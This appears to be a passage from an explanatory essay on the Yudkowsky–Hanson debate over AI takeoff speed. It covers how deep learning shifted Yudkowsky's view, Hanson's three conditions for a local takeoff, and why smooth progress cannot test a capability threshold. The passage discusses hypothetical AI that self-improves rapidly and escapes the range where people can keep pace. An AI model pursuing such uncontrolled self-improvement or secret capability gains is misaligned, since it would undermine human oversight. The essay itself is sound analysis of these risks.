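Language models strengthened Yudkowsky's view further. In a discussion with Ngo, he said that Christiano's arguments hadn't shifted his view, but that AlphaZero (the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero) and the whole deep learning revolution had shifted it a lot. He has since written that events went even further in the direction he had argued for than he did, because simple designs generalised and improved so quickly with more computing power.

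If AI can gain ability quickly just by using more hardware, it can become very capable before any self-improvement starts. Yudkowsky therefore found it more plausible that AI might spend some time around or above human level without becoming superintelligent. This was a change from "Hard Takeoff", in which he expected AI to pass quickly through the human range.

Other readers of the debate think deep learning contradicts both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions. Neither expected general abilities to come from training a simple network on an enormous amount of human writing. The simplicity of the method fits Yudkowsky's view, and its need for human knowledge and hardware fits Hanson's.

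Hanson hasn't changed his mind about the main point. In September 2019 he told AI Impacts that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into the risks of AI, because people would know more later. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears*, Hanson (2023) writes that a local takeoff needs three things that rarely happen: a very lumpy advance, a technology that improves abilities across the board, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for a long time.

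If each of these happened independently in one case in ten, all three would happen together in one case in a thousand. But a reader pointed out that the first two probably go together, since an AI that could improve itself would be likely to make large and rapid advances. If they always went together, the figure would be one in a hundred. That is ten times higher, but still low enough to support Hanson's conclusion that a local takeoff is unlikely.

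### What a smooth record can't show

Smooth progress so far is evidence against a threshold only if the threshold could have been in the part of the route that AI has already covered. Suppose someone in 2008 divided the route to fully automated AI research into ten equal steps and thought there was a 50% chance of a threshold somewhere along it. Suppose also that AI has since completed six steps without a jump. If the threshold was equally likely to be at any step, the chance that there is one falls to about 29%. If it could only have been at the last step, the chance is still 50%.

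Yudkowsky's view is closer to the second case. He has said that his strong prediction applies to AI well above the level of John von Neumann, and that the further below this level an AI is, the less sure he is that it would take off. None of the progress described here therefore tests his main claim. This also makes the claim very hard to refute in advance, because someone who expected a takeoff at one threshold and didn't see it could always move the threshold to the next stage.

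Evidence from before a threshold can be useful if people know what to measure, as Fermi did with his nuclear pile. For AI, the equivalent measurement is how much further progress each gain produces. Current estimates are near the critical value, but they are uncertain enough that the true value could be above or below it.
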